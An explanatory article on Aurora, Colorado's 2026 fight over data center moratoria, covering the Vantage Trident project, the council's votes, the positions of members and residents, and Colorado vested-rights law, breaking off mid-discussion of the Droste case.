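# The canceled special meeting on a data center moratorium in Aurora, Colorado, October 2026

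## Aurora's council, the Trident data center and the August vote

In October 2026, Mayor Mike Coffman of Aurora, Colorado, canceled a special city council meeting on an indefinite moratorium on data centers. He did not expect the measure to pass, according to *Mayor Coffman cancels special meeting over Aurora data center moratorium, citing votes* (Harford, 2026), published on October 19 in the local newspaper Sentinel Colorado.

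Aurora is a city of about 400,000 people on the eastern edge of Denver. A moratorium is a legal pause on accepting or approving a kind of development, either for a set time or indefinitely. Mattoon, Illinois, adopted one in September, and the city's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes a moratorium as "a temporary pause or suspension of activity." Businesses already operating can continue. An indefinite moratorium lasts until the council acts to lift it.

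The council rejected a data center moratorium on August 10, with Coffman casting the deciding vote against it. The October special meeting was canceled, and in November the council passed a moratorium lasting through September 2027 (Harford, 2026, *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027*).

### Why developers want to build in Aurora

A data center is a building full of servers, the computers that store files and run software for people elsewhere. It also holds the equipment that powers and cools the servers. Much of the local argument over data centers is about their need for electricity and cooling.

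AI has raised demand because large AI models take far more computation than ordinary web services. Developers train a model by running thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months, and each answer the finished model gives takes further computation. The biggest technology companies do this work on "hyperscale" campuses, which News From The States, a network of state news outlets, describes as enormous sites that draw enormous amounts of power. S&P Global projected that Virginia's data centers alone would need more than 33 gigawatts by 2030, more than all U.S. data centers had needed about four years before the forecast. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

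Colorado's only hyperscale data center site so far is QTS's campus in Aurora, south of Denver International Airport, according to News From The States. The campus is still under construction, and its planned capacity of over 177 megawatts should make it one of the biggest customers of Xcel Energy, the region's electric utility, according to The Center Square's *Aurora decides to regulate, but not ban, data centers* (2026). More sites may follow. The property firm CBRE attributes developers' interest in Aurora to its available land and power, according to Axios' *Aurora mulls data center limits* (2026).

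Other Colorado governments had acted to limit data centers before Aurora's council took up the question. Denver's council voted unanimously in May 2026 to pause new data centers for up to a year, and Jefferson County approved a ten-month pause. In June, Longmont chose a cap on energy use instead. The small town of Lochbuie adopted a five-year moratorium, the longest of the three pauses.

### How the council votes

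Aurora's council has ten members, six elected by ward and four elected citywide, and a mayor who breaks ties. Mayor Mike Coffman, a former congressman, first won the office in 2019, and his current term runs to November 2027, according to the City of Aurora's *Mayor Mike Coffman*. The city charter makes the mayor's job full-time, but on questions that need a simple majority, his vote is decisive only when the ten members split evenly, as they did on data centers.

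The council sets policy and votes on proposed rules that the city manager, Jason Batchelor, brings to it, mostly at regular meetings. A special meeting is held outside the regular schedule for stated business. Mayor Coffman had called the October special meeting days before he canceled it, as Harford (2026) reported in *Mayor Coffman calls for special meeting to reconsider Aurora data center moratorium*.

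### The Trident proposal

The October dispute centered on Trident, a project that Vantage Data Centers proposed for northeast Aurora, near the Windler and Green Valley Ranch neighborhoods. Vantage is a Denver company that builds hyperscale campuses. The fullest description of the plan is in a trade directory, Baxtel's *Vantage*, which lists two two-story buildings totaling about 860,000 square feet on a 108-acre lot at 23001 East 48th Avenue. The city's case number was DA-1707-46. In October 2026 the city was still reviewing the site plan, a detailed drawing of the project that it must review before it can permit construction, so Vantage could not yet build at the time of the canceled meeting.

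If all the floors were about the same size, the two buildings would cover some ten acres, less than a tenth of the lot. Electrical and cooling equipment would take up more land, but the distance from Trident to the nearest house still depended a good deal on where on the lot Vantage put the data center.

Baxtel lists Xcel as the utility but gives no power demand or cooling method. For a rough comparison, Vantage Data Centers (2025) announced a 224-megawatt campus near Reno, Nevada, in response to demand for AI capacity, with four buildings and more than a million square feet. At that density, Trident would draw somewhat under 200 megawatts, in the same range as the QTS campus. Data centers vary widely in how densely they pack equipment, so this estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

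Vantage has since abandoned the site because of concerns about the nearby neighborhoods, as Harford (2026) reported in *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations*.

### The June town hall

Aurora's debate began with emails to Amy Wiles, the council member for Ward II, rather than with Trident. Many of the emails called for a moratorium on new data centers. Her ward has a lot of open land, and she considered it the most likely place in the city for future data centers. Before making a proposal, Wiles organized a town hall for June 29 at the Aurora Central Library. She said she wanted residents to be able "to hear from experts, to make their concerns known, or their support known," the television station KOAA reported. Both Wiles and the announcement described the meeting as general and unconnected to any pending project, according to Sentinel Colorado.

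Axios reported that roughly 80 residents and officials came. Wiles, who had toured the QTS campus that month, told the crowd, "I guess I didn't realize that the 'cloud' isn't like a cloud."

Residents pressed the officials on environmental effects, starting with water. Marshall Brown, the general manager of Aurora Water, said the city's nine data centers together use 0.3% of its supply. That figure covers only existing data centers, and residents were worried about growth. The city counted another five in the development process. Brown also said the city's standards effectively rule out facilities that rely heavily on evaporative cooling, in which water carries heat away by evaporating and has to be continually replaced. A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid and uses much less.

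Batchelor answered at the meeting that Aurora already limited where data centers could go. The code allows them in industrial zones, airport districts and zones that mix offices with industry. In some other mixed-use zones, a data center is a conditional use, which requires case-by-case approval, with public hearings and a final decision by the council. Wiles did not think these limits were enough. She told Sentinel Colorado before the August vote that some of the permitted areas "are right up against neighborhoods."

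Some of the concerns people raised at the library were outside the scope of any zoning code. Paige Dayton, who is 20, talked about people her age who were out of work or could not see how to break into industries that AI was taking over. She argued that AI could not expand without new data centers. Axios interpreted the local debate as partly a stand-in for such anxieties. That seems fair, though the question that went to the council six weeks later was narrower, concerning land and water.

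### The vote of August 10

Wiles took her proposal directly to the council because she considered it "fairly time-sensitive." The proposal consisted of a resolution and an ordinance, and its main feature was a six-month pause on new data centers while the city wrote rules for them. She had studied other cities, including Fairfax, Virginia, and Aurora, Illinois. The City of Aurora, Illinois' *New Data Center and Warehouse Regulations* (2026) records that the Illinois city wrote its rules during a 180-day moratorium and adopted them in March 2026. Wiles argued that six months was a fair middle ground between people who wanted no moratorium and people who wanted a ban.

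Councilmember Curtis Gardner offered a second resolution without a pause. Both his resolution and Wiles's would prohibit evaporative cooling, which Brown said in June the city's standards already came close to doing. Both also called for setbacks, or minimum distances between data centers and other uses such as homes, and left room for further rules. Wiles also wanted limits on where data centers could be built, along with special or conditional use permits. Gardner's setbacks and landscape buffers would apply only in certain areas, such as mixed-use developments. Neither measure would have applied to projects already in the development process.

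The discussion ran for two hours and grew heated, according to the television station Denver7. The members of the public who spoke favored Wiles's broader rules. They raised the issues of water and electricity, and several liked the idea of giving the city six months to do its research. Some of her opponents on the council answered that they did not want to drive business away and that data centers bring in a lot of revenue, more than $24 million by Batchelor's figure. Wiles replied that her resolution was not anti-business but "simply an ask to get things right."

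The members split 5–5 on her resolution, and Coffman broke the tie against it, so it failed 6–5. Gardner's resolution then passed 7–4. Sentinel Colorado named the members who opposed each measure, and the other votes in this table follow by elimination.

| Voter | Wiles's resolution (pause and rules) | Gardner's resolution (rules only) |
|---|---|---|
| Rob Andrews, Françoise Bergan, Curtis Gardner, Stephanie Hancock, Angela Lawson | Against | For |
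| Alison Coombs, Alli Jackson, Ruben Medina, Amy Wiles | For | Against |
| Gianina Horton | For | For |
| Mayor Mike Coffman | Against | For |

The 7–4 tally on Gardner's resolution adds up to eleven votes, so the mayor's vote apparently counted on that resolution too, although there was no tie for him to break. Horton seems to have been the only member who wanted the pause and, when it failed, voted for rules without it.

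News reports disagree on how long the moratorium rejected in August would have lasted. Denver7 and The Center Square both report that the council voted down a six-month moratorium. Sentinel Colorado reports that the six-month plan was a separate item, which came off the agenda at the start of the meeting, and that the failed resolution contained an indefinite pause on new applications. The Sentinel's account is probably more accurate, because it is more detailed and fits the two-part package that Wiles had proposed. The Center Square's wording is also so close to Denver7's that the two may not be independent reports. If the Sentinel is right, the council never voted on the six-month pause in August, and the indefinite moratorium that Coffman wanted it to consider in October was close to something it had already rejected.

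Coffman told the meeting that he based his vote on the 30-day timeline for the narrower rules. Gardner's resolution gave the city manager 35 days, until mid-September, to recommend changes. A pause does less good if the rules are only a month away, since few developers could file in the meantime. But this argument depended on the city keeping to that schedule, and within weeks Batchelor expected a final vote in late September or early October, according to Denver7's *Aurora city council takes first steps toward data center regulations*.

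Trident did not come up in the reported debate that night. Seven weeks later, on September 29, Harford (2026) covered residents' anger over it in *Proposed Trident data center proposal in northeast sparks anger among residents*. On a simple majority, one changed vote would have reversed the August result. By October 5 the mayor, who had cast the deciding vote in August, was trying to stop Trident, as Harford (2026) reported in *Aurora Mayor Coffman seeks to halt Trident data center project*.

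## The canceled meeting and the votes that followed

People from the neighborhoods around the Trident site complained angrily to the council on Monday, September 28. One speaker, apparently a retiree, told the members that they too would retire one day and said he or she hoped they would not be "betrayed by developers and government officials," Harford reported. A week after this backlash, Mayor Coffman moved to stop the project. Harford wrote that he wanted to do so "regardless of the litigation risk that the city may face," which included a possible lawsuit from Vantage.

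By mid-October the council still had not adopted the rules that Coffman had counted on when he voted against a pause, and residents now had a specific project to object to. Either could have changed his mind, though the backlash probably influenced him more.

On Thursday, October 15, he called the special meeting to reconsider a moratorium. The council voted on the question on October 26 anyway, so the special meeting could have brought a decision forward by a week and a half at most. Even a few days can matter, because developers can keep filing new applications until a pause takes effect. Microsoft applied that same month to build a different data center in northeast Aurora, according to The Denver Focal's *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026).

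Coffman canceled the meeting on Monday, October 19, four days after calling it.

### "Without their votes"

Harford quoted Coffman as saying, "Without their votes, the passage of an indefinite data center moratorium is unlikely." This is puzzling because, if the August votes had held, the mayor and the five members who backed a pause then would have won 6–5.

That majority had no votes to spare. The table starts from the August lineup, with Coffman now assumed to vote yes, and changes one thing at a time.

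| Change since August | Members for and against | Result by simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5–5, and Coffman breaks the tie | Passes 6–5 |
| One supporter is absent or abstains | 4–5 | Fails |
| One supporter votes no | 4–6 | Fails |
| One opponent is absent | 5–4 | Passes |
| One opponent votes yes | 6–4 | Passes |

The results would be the same if the mayor voted on every measure instead of only on ties. With one supporter missing, for example, his vote would make the count 5–5, and a tied motion fails.

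So Coffman either had lost some of the August supporters or needed more than a simple majority. The simplest explanation for a lost supporter is that one member couldn't attend the special meeting, which would have been enough to defeat the measure. But in that case, Coffman only had to wait a week for the vote on October 26.

Some supporters may instead have disliked an indefinite term. That would be surprising if all five had accepted an indefinite pause in August, as Sentinel Colorado's account implies, but less so if they had voted for only six months, as Denver7 reported. Wiles is the only council member besides Coffman named in the tags on Sentinel Colorado's story about the cancellation. That could mean hers was one of the missing votes, but it could just as well reflect her role in proposing the original pause.

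The other possibility is that only Coffman had changed position and six votes were too few. Denver7 described the August measure as an emergency resolution. Many cities require a supermajority for emergency legislation because it takes effect at once and skips the usual second vote. If the October measure needed two-thirds of the ten members, or seven votes, the August supporters plus the mayor would have been at least one short. "Their votes" would then mean the votes of August opponents whom Coffman had hoped to win over.

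This explanation also has a problem. Both outlets treated Coffman's vote in August as decisive, which makes sense only if a simple majority would have carried the resolution. But a resolution that tells staff to prepare rules can require a different number of votes than an ordinance that stops applications.

### Vantage asks the city to wait

Three days after the cancellation, Vantage, which was looking for another site, asked Aurora to hold off on both the moratorium and the new rules in the meantime, according to Harford (2026), in *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium*.

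The request makes sense from the developer's side. A new site would normally need a new application, so a moratorium could have kept Vantage from building anywhere else in Aurora. New rules on setbacks or zoning could have eliminated some of the sites it was considering. A moratorium could also have worked against the neighbors. The August proposals had exempted projects already in the development process, and a moratorium with the same exemption would have blocked Vantage from moving within the city but left its existing application active, giving it more reason to stay where it was.

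Coffman refused, saying that he would not support delaying either measure and that he wanted rules to "ensure that we never have another Trident situation again." His refusal was reasonable, since the offer included no commitment. Two weeks later, Vantage still had not promised to move the project. Mark Freeman, apparently speaking for the developer, said, "No decision has been made to relocate the project," as reported by Harford (2026) in *Aurora Mayor Coffman pursues data center moratorium amid calls for new regs*.

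Still, the request probably made it easier to vote no, because council members uneasy about a moratorium could now hope that Trident would leave without one and that the city would avoid a lawsuit.

### The defeats of October 26 and November 9

The council rejected the moratorium on Monday, October 26, as residents called out "shame." Gary Zimmerman told the members, "We needed this moratorium and you all failed us," and his neighbors cheered, according to Harford (2026) in *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of ‘shame’*.

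Coffman's count of the support a week earlier was therefore correct. The defeat also makes it unlikely that a scheduling problem caused the cancellation, because at least one supporter would have had to miss the later meeting too.

By November 6, Mayor Coffman was again pursuing a moratorium, but it failed on November 9. This was the third defeat for a moratorium in three months and the second since Coffman began supporting one. The same night, the council advanced a ban on tax incentives for data centers (Harford, 2026, *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push*).

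Dislike of the indefinite term alone doesn't easily explain two defeats in a row with Mayor Coffman in favor. Five members who had wanted a pause in August and Coffman, who wanted one in October, could have agreed on a fixed term and passed it 6–5. His insistence on an indefinite moratorium may have prevented that, at least in October.

A higher threshold explains the defeats more simply, because it doesn't require any August supporter to have changed sides. It also fits the little that is known about the opposition. Sentinel Colorado tagged all five August opponents (Andrews, Bergan, Gardner, Hancock and Lawson) on its reports of both defeats, which suggests that they were still central to the dispute. Five opponents can block a measure that needs seven of ten votes, but not one that needs a simple majority if the other five members and the mayor all support it. This is an inference from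 the numbers, and the results would be the same if a single supporter had quietly changed sides.

### What changed before November 23

By November 18, another proposed moratorium was headed for a vote, along with a rule on relocating Trident, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Another proposed Aurora data center moratorium and Trident relocation rule face vote* (2026). The council passed a moratorium on Monday, November 23, that runs for about ten months, through September 2027. Coffman had asked for an indefinite one in October.

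"I'm just grateful that the nightmare is over with and that you prevailed," Coffman said, according to Harford. The "nightmare" was presumably Trident. Vantage had agreed to move the project by the time of the vote, The Denver Focal reported. Tara Miller, a member of Join Unite, a nonprofit that residents formed to oppose Trident, recalled that they "were so excited to hear that Vantage had decided to move."

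Vantage must have made that decision after November 6, when Freeman said there was none. It may have done so in the last few days before the vote, since Sentinel Colorado was still reporting Freeman's statement on November 18. The day after the vote, The Denver Focal's *Vantage Data Centers Abandons Trident Site in Aurora* (2026) reported the withdrawal, crediting the television station 9News, and linked it to public pressure over energy use and transparency. Harford said the reason was concern about the nearby neighborhoods. Her account is more reliable, because The Denver Focal was summarizing another outlet's story and did not yet have the project's location or size.

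Vantage's decision is the clearest difference between the two November votes. Residents had been pressing the council since September, and the pressure was already intense on October 26, so it does not explain why the result changed in those two weeks. The delay in writing rules does not explain it either. The city had missed its original schedule well before November 9, and the rules were still unfinished after the moratorium passed, according to The Denver Focal's *Aurora City Council Weighs New Data Center Rules After Vantage Withdraws Plans* (2026).

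The withdrawal could have won votes because a moratorium no longer looked like a move against one company that might sue, and because members who had preferred to let Vantage leave voluntarily had no more reason to wait. The relocation rule may also have helped. If it was meant to let Vantage move elsewhere in Aurora despite the moratorium, it removed the conflict that had led the company to ask for a delay in October.

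The end date probably mattered too, though its effect is harder to judge. A member who had objected to stopping data centers indefinitely could accept a pause that expired automatically. If the measure still needed seven votes, at least one of the five August opponents must have switched to yes, assuming that every member was present and the August supporters voted yes again. If it needed only a simple majority, the August supporters and Coffman could have passed it on their own.

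## The case for a pause and the case for rules without one

In August the mayor and all ten council members voted for at least one resolution calling for new data center rules. They disagreed about how strict the rules should be and whether the city should keep taking applications while it wrote them. Trident's neighbors and Vantage joined the argument in the fall and cared mostly about where one project would stand.

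### Wiles: a fixed pause

Amy Wiles argued that the city did not yet know enough to regulate well. A moratorium would "allow us the time to research best practices," she told The Center Square, and to hear from residents before deciding. She also thought stricter zoning would do the city little harm. Aurora has plenty of industrial and warehouse land, so developers could still build there without putting data centers next to neighborhoods.

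Her two main aims were to keep data centers away from homes and to limit the centers' water use, and she was also considering limits on noise and size, according to Sentinel Colorado. After the August vote, she told The Center Square that she would support requiring a cost-benefit analysis for each project that weighed its economic benefits against its demands for water, energy and infrastructure. She wanted operators to report their energy and water use publicly. Asked whether the city should require clean energy or leave energy to Xcel and state regulators, she said she would "like to see a combination of both."

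City staff could probably draft a ban on evaporative cooling within the 35 days in Gardner's resolution. A cost-benefit requirement is harder to draft, because it has to specify who does the analysis, what counts as a benefit and what happens when a project scores badly. Anyone who wanted most of Wiles's list therefore had good reason to want more time.

That explains the six-month length but not the stop on applications. Cities usually stop applications because developers who expect stricter rules have an incentive to file before those rules take effect.

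Other governments have made the same case. Wilson (2026) reports in *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data center development* that Colorado communities that adopted moratoriums did so to research which local rules make sense. Seattle's council members gave a similar reason for their proposed one-year pause, Sundberg (2026) reports in *Seattle Advances Data Center Moratorium, Amid Public Backlash*. Seattle organizer Evan Sutton told Sundberg that he would rather shut down hyperscale companies altogether, but that a pause followed by strong standards would be "a significant win."

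Wiles was trying to hold together a similar coalition. She preferred rules to a total ban for now, and a pause let people who wanted either one support the same measure. But a council member who opposed a ban could reasonably wonder whether the pause was the first step toward one.

Her argument also has a gap. She told The Center Square that she expected the council majority to "favor large business over community concerns," but the same majority would have voted on the rules at the end of a six-month pause. More time would have helped her only if research or public pressure changed some votes. Public pressure seems to have changed the mayor's vote, but that happened without a pause.

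### Coffman: a pause with no end date

Coffman had voted no in August because he expected narrower rules within about a month. The rules did not come in that time, so he could support a moratorium in October without contradicting what he had said in August.

But his public statements that month were about Trident. When he turned down Vantage's request for a delay, he insisted on an indefinite moratorium and "the necessary regulations," Harford reported. This suggests that by "indefinite" he meant until the rules were ready.

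Coffman had favored tougher treatment of large projects before the backlash. In late August, when council members were divided over whether rules should depend on a facility's size, he argued for "different standards for different sizes of a data center," according to Denver7. Such rules could be stricter for a campus like Trident than for a small server building.

The best argument for leaving out an end date is that the city had already missed its own schedule. A fixed pause can expire before the rules are finished, and extending it takes another vote. Larimer County, in northern Colorado, adopted a pause in January 2026 and has extended it twice, most recently to February 2027. Aurora's council had split evenly in August, so Wiles and her allies could not count on winning an extension. Under an indefinite moratorium, the members who wanted to reopen applications would need to win a vote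 instead.

Opponents could object to it for the same reason. With no deadline, the council is under less pressure to finish the rules, and members who want no data centers can block them by stalling. A developer can plan around a pause that ends in September 2027, but holding land or arranging financing is hard for a project with no date.

### The neighbors: notice and distance

On the day of the September protest, Ray Czaplewski said, "We were blindsided by it" (quoted in Harford, 2026, *Aurora neighbors plan to flood City Council Monday*). He was complaining about the lack of notice as well as the building. City staff had said at the June town hall that five data centers were in the development process, but residents couldn't tell from that total which one was near their homes.

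Aurora's zoning may be part of the reason. Zones that allow data centers outright don't require the public hearings that come with a conditional use. If the Trident lot was in one of those zones, the city's review could have been far along before most neighbors heard of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust* describes a lack of transparency and public input in data center development across the state.

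Join Unite, the residents' nonprofit, opposed one project, a narrower aim than a citywide ban. Tara Miller welcomed Vantage's decision to move without insisting that the company leave Aurora. Speakers at the August meeting, before Trident became a public fight, also asked mainly for limits on location. Sentinel Colorado reported that they wanted stricter zoning, setbacks and landscape buffers.

Even people who campaign for a ban may be motivated by one site. In Trenton, Ohio, residents petitioned to prohibit data centers over 25 megawatts after months of opposing a 250-megawatt project, according to WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026). Barry Blankenship, who lives half a mile from the site, told the station that he wanted a ban "because of its location."

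Trident's neighbors seem to have wanted distance more than a ban, but some other opponents of data centers in Aurora had concerns that moving the buildings farther from homes would not address. Jeffrey McFarland told Denver7 that he was "actively against this in its entirety" because of the drought. He also doubted that many people in the city would benefit. Arvin Martinez worried about water and about neighbors who already struggled to pay their electricity bills, according to Denver7.

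The neighbors' support for a moratorium is a little puzzling, since the version proposed in August would have exempted projects already in the development process. Some of the people who shouted "shame" in October may have thought a moratorium would stop Trident, which would be understandable because Coffman was seeking a moratorium and trying to stop Trident in the same weeks. Others may have wanted to prevent the next project or to see the council take their side.

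The best argument for a pause is that a mistake would be much harder for nearby residents to undo than for the developer. Vantage had not started building and could look for other land. A retired couple who had bought a house nearby would have to sell it, possibly at a loss, or live beside the data center for decades.

### Gardner and the August opponents: rules without a pause

Curtis Gardner told Sentinel Colorado that he wanted "appropriate safeguards, both for residents and businesses that operate within the city." He saw his resolution as balancing residents' concerns with allowing companies to operate.

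Aurora's existing rules help the case for regulating data centers without a pause. The city already restricted them to certain zones, applied its guide for large water users to them and held them to the same noise limits as other businesses. If the main gaps were cooling and setbacks, the council could fill them without halting new applications.

A six-month pause would also have had a limited effect. It would not have affected the five projects already in the development process, and even without a pause, any new application would have needed city review before construction. On this view, the city would have discouraged investors while stopping a handful of applications at most. The weakness in this argument is that one of those applications could be for a very large campus, and an application filed early might escape the new rules.

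Some opponents of Wiles's resolution also pointed to revenue. City Manager Jason Batchelor gave a figure of more than $24 million, but Sentinel Colorado did not say what period it covered. The figure would be a strong argument for keeping developers interested if it were annual, but a much weaker one if it covered the whole life of the city's nine data centers.

The coverage mostly leaves out individual members' reasons. Sentinel Colorado attributed the arguments about revenue and driving away business to "some council members" without naming them. The Center Square asked the rest of the council for interviews, and only Wiles responded. The votes of Rob Andrews, Françoise Bergan, Stephanie Hancock and Angela Lawson don't by themselves show whether they shared Gardner's reasoning.

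The other side's reasons are not much better documented. Gianina Horton, who voted for both resolutions, wanted the city to study noise even though that "may be costly," Denver7 reported. Her position makes sense if she mainly wanted good rules and saw a pause as useful but not essential.

By November, the five August opponents may also have been proposing a ban on tax breaks. Harford's November 6 report on Coffman's renewed push covered calls for such a ban and for new rules, and the only council members tagged in it, besides the mayor, are those five. The tags don't show who proposed the ban, but it would have suited the opponents' position because it would have let companies build in Aurora without a public subsidy.

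Alison Coombs, who had backed the pause in August, pointed out that the council already had "the ability to vote on every sales and use tax incentive," according to Harford. If the council could already refuse each request, the main effect of a ban on incentives would be that developers would know in advance not to ask. That might deter a company that was counting on a tax break, but it would not limit how close to homes a data center could be built.

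### Vantage: time to find another site

Vantage's request for a delay looks better for the neighbors than Coffman's refusal suggests. The neighbors wanted the data center farther away, and Vantage was looking for another site. If it found one, they would get most of what they wanted without a lawsuit. Vantage would also have taken a risk by giving up a site under review before it knew whether Aurora would accept an application for a different one.

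Vantage asked the city to act first, a problem that a trade would have solved. The company would withdraw its application, and the city would let it apply elsewhere during the moratorium. The relocation rule, which appeared in November according to Sentinel Colorado, may have been such a deal.

### The call for evidence about the site

On October 15, the day Coffman called the special meeting, Sentinel Colorado's editorial board asked for "vetted, site-specific evidence" to separate real hazards from speculation in *Only facts and details can solve Aurora's data center dilemma* (2026). All sides were short of such evidence. Aurora Water's 0.3% figure for existing data centers doesn't show a family in Windler what Trident would use. A neighbor's fear of noise is no better as evidence until someone knows what equipment Vantage would install and how far away it would be.

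It is less clear which side this argument helps. Gathering evidence takes time, which favors a pause. But the most useful facts about a site come from a developer's application, and a moratorium stops new applications. The city could get around this by using a pause to decide what every application must disclose, such as peak power demand, cooling method and expected noise at the nearest home. Wiles's proposals for public reporting and cost-benefit analysis came closest to that.

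### National opinion

People elsewhere shared the anger in Aurora. Sundberg reported that in a Gallup poll from the first half of March 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centers in their communities. She also cited a May poll by The Economist and YouGov in which 71% of respondents thought AI was "moving too fast." The Wall Street Journal counted at least 48 data center projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in 2025.

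The Gallup result fits the neighbors' position better than the case for a moratorium. It concerns construction in people's own communities, and someone who objects to that may not object to a data center in an industrial district across the county. It also doesn't show how many people would accept a data center with a large setback and strict limits on water use.

Opponents in Trenton petitioned to put a city charter amendment to voters on the November 2026 ballot, WYSU reported.

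None of the council members quoted in the local coverage cited the national polls or ballot campaigns in other cities.

### Three questions that divide the positions

Much of the disagreement is over three questions, and a council member's answers to them largely determine which position makes sense.

- **Does a pause reach projects already filed?** Wiles's August proposal would have left them alone. If any moratorium has to do the same, it could not have given Trident's neighbors what they most wanted, and Coffman needed some other way to stop the project.
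- **Which harms can a city control?** Aurora can set distances from homes and restrict cooling methods. It has no authority over energy impacts, which fall to Xcel and the Public Utilities Commission, the state body that regulates utilities, according to Denver7. The more a resident's objection is about electricity bills, the less any city rule can do about it, with or without a pause.
- **Do rules get written without a pause?** Gardner's approach depends on the city finishing them before many more developers file. Coffman accepted that bet in August and had given up on it by October.

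## Whether a moratorium can stop a project already filed

Under Colorado law, the rules in force when a developer files a complete application generally continue to govern it. A moratorium passed in October would therefore probably not have stopped Trident, which was already in review. Harford reported on October 5 that Mayor Coffman wanted to halt the project regardless of the litigation risk, so he evidently expected a legal fight. The size of that risk depended on how far the city's review had progressed.

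### What a developer gains by filing

Colorado protects developers at two points. The city must judge a project by the rules in effect when the developer files it, and approval gives the developer a right to build it.

Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Applications--approval by local government*, only the laws and regulations in effect when a developer submits an application for a "site specific development plan" can govern the city's decision. Such a plan describes the type and intensity of use for a particular parcel. *C.R.S. Section 24-68-102* requires the application to be "substantially complete," so a rough sketch doesn't count. If a city reviews a project in several stages, the date of the first application determines which laws apply.

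Legislators added the filing rule in 1999. *Changes to Colorado's Vested Property Rights Law* (Levy, 1999) described that year's bill as the first major overhaul since 1987 and a compromise between homebuilders and local governments. The rule has the same wording in *Applications*, a section of the 2026 Colorado Revised Statutes.

Approval gives stronger protection. Under *C.R.S. Section 24-68-103*, a developer gets a "vested property right" when the local government approves the plan after notice and a public hearing. Favorable zoning alone does not create one. Once the right exists, *C.R.S. Section 24-68-105* bars the city from imposing a moratorium on the project unless one of these applies:

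- The landowner consents.
- Someone discovers a serious hazard at or near the site that nobody could reasonably have found before approval.
- The city pays the landowner's costs since approval, including site preparation, financing fees and consultants.

The payment does not cover any fall in the land's value, so stopping a project could be fairly cheap the week after approval but very expensive a year later.

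| Stage of the project | What the developer has | Effect of a later moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| No complete application | No protection under the statute | Applies |
| Complete application in review | The rules from the filing date | Probably cannot block the project, except for urgent health or safety reasons |
| Approved after notice and a public hearing | A vested right to build | Barred, with the exceptions above |

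*C.R.S. Section 24-68-106* also preserves judges' older power to find a vested right under common law, the law that courts develop through their decisions. Levy explains that such a right protects landowners who have already taken substantial steps toward a project.

The filing rule gives developers a legal reason to apply before stricter rules arrive, which strengthens Wiles's case for a pause.

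The table has "probably" in the middle row because the filing rule does not mention moratoria, while the section on vested rights does. A city could argue that legislators would have named moratoria in both places if they had meant to bar them in both. It could also argue that a moratorium only delays the decision, and that the old rules will still apply when it ends. The developer would answer that a moratorium passed after filing is a new law, and that the statute allows only those in force at filing.

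The developer's reading seems stronger, especially against an indefinite moratorium, because a delay with no end has much the same effect as a denial. The best-known Colorado case on moratoria, the Colorado Supreme Court's *Droste v. Board of County Commissioners of the County of Pitkin* (2007), doesn't settle the point, because the landowners had discussed three possible applications with the county but had not filed any when the moratorium began.

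### The exception for health and safety

The Colorado Revised Statutes allow a city to apply a new law to pending applications when the law is "necessary for the immediate preservation of public health and safety." This provision was probably the best legal basis for using a moratorium to stop Trident.

Colorado courts give cities wide latitude to decide that they need a moratorium, including in an emergency, according to Doering (2026) in *Legal Corner*, a column of the Colorado Municipal League, an association of the state's cities and towns. Cities commonly declare an emergency in nearly the same words that the exception uses, so Aurora's council could have put the required finding in the moratorium.

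Still, it would have been hard to show that the danger was immediate. Baxtel lists 2028 as the planned year for Trident's first building, so any noise or pollution from running the data center was at least a year away. The city could have used that time to write a rule addressing a specific harm. The council would also have needed the kind of site-specific evidence that Sentinel Colorado's editorial board found missing in October. Courts also have a reason to read the exception narrowly, because the filing rule would protect almost nobody if the exception covered every large project that worried its neighbors.

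### What Vantage could have won in court

Because the city had not approved Trident's site plan, Vantage had no vested right under the statute, but it probably had the right to a decision under the old rules.

Those rules may have given the city few grounds to refuse the project. The City of Aurora's *Development Applications*, which reflects the code as of 2024, divides the city into three subareas. In Subareas A and B, most large projects go to the Planning and Zoning Commission for a public hearing. The commission can reject a plan that is incompatible with its surroundings in size and scale, or that does too little to reduce its effects on the area. In Subarea C, planning staff approve a plan without a hearing if it meets the existing standards, unless the developer asks for major exceptions to the code.

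According to city records, land about a mile north of the Trident site is in Subarea C, so the Trident site was probably in Subarea C too. If so, the neighbors had no commission hearing where they could argue that the building was too big for its surroundings.

If the council had applied a moratorium to Trident anyway, Vantage would most naturally have asked a court to order the city to continue the review. A large payment looks less likely, because the statute's compensation covers costs after approval and the city had not approved anything. Vantage might have had a better claim under an older agreement covering the land. The City of Aurora's *General Provisions* (2019) left existing development and annexation agreements intact when the city rewrote its development code that year.

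A moratorium would have exposed Aurora to a lawsuit, but the city probably risked losing the case and paying lawyers more than it risked owing Vantage the value of a data center. The legal risk would have grown after approval, which gave Coffman a reason to hurry.

### When a pause becomes a taking

A landowner with no protection under the vested rights law can still argue that a moratorium is a "taking," for which the government must pay. A regulation that goes too far in restricting the use of land can be a taking even if the government doesn't seize the land.

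The main federal case is *Tahoe-Sierra*. In 2002, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a 32-month moratorium on development around Lake Tahoe in that case. Doering explains that courts weigh a moratorium's economic impact, how much it interferes with expectations backed by investment, and the character of the government's action.

A short citywide pause would probably pass this test, because the owner of a data center site keeps the land and can build later or sell it. A Colorado appeals court has held that, "absent extraordinary delay," changes in value during a temporary moratorium are part of owning property. Colorado courts also tend to treat the hope of getting a permit as too speculative to require compensation. A company that bought land in Aurora after the June town hall would have an even weaker claim, because it could have foreseen new restrictions.

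Vantage's best argument might have been about the character of the city's action, since a pause that gives a city time to plan looks different from one aimed at a single company. Its lawyers could have cited Coffman's remark about "another Trident situation," which Harford quoted, as evidence that the moratorium targeted Vantage.

### Why an indefinite term is riskier

The Supreme Court suggested in *Tahoe-Sierra* that moratoria longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism," though it treated length as only one factor.

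Both sides can find support in *Droste*. In 2003 Pitkin County, which includes Aspen, stopped processing most development applications in part of the county while it wrote a master plan that the state required by January 2004. The county first expected the pause to last 60 days but extended it to about ten months in all. The Droste family, which owned roughly 925 acres there, argued that state law limited such moratoria to six months.

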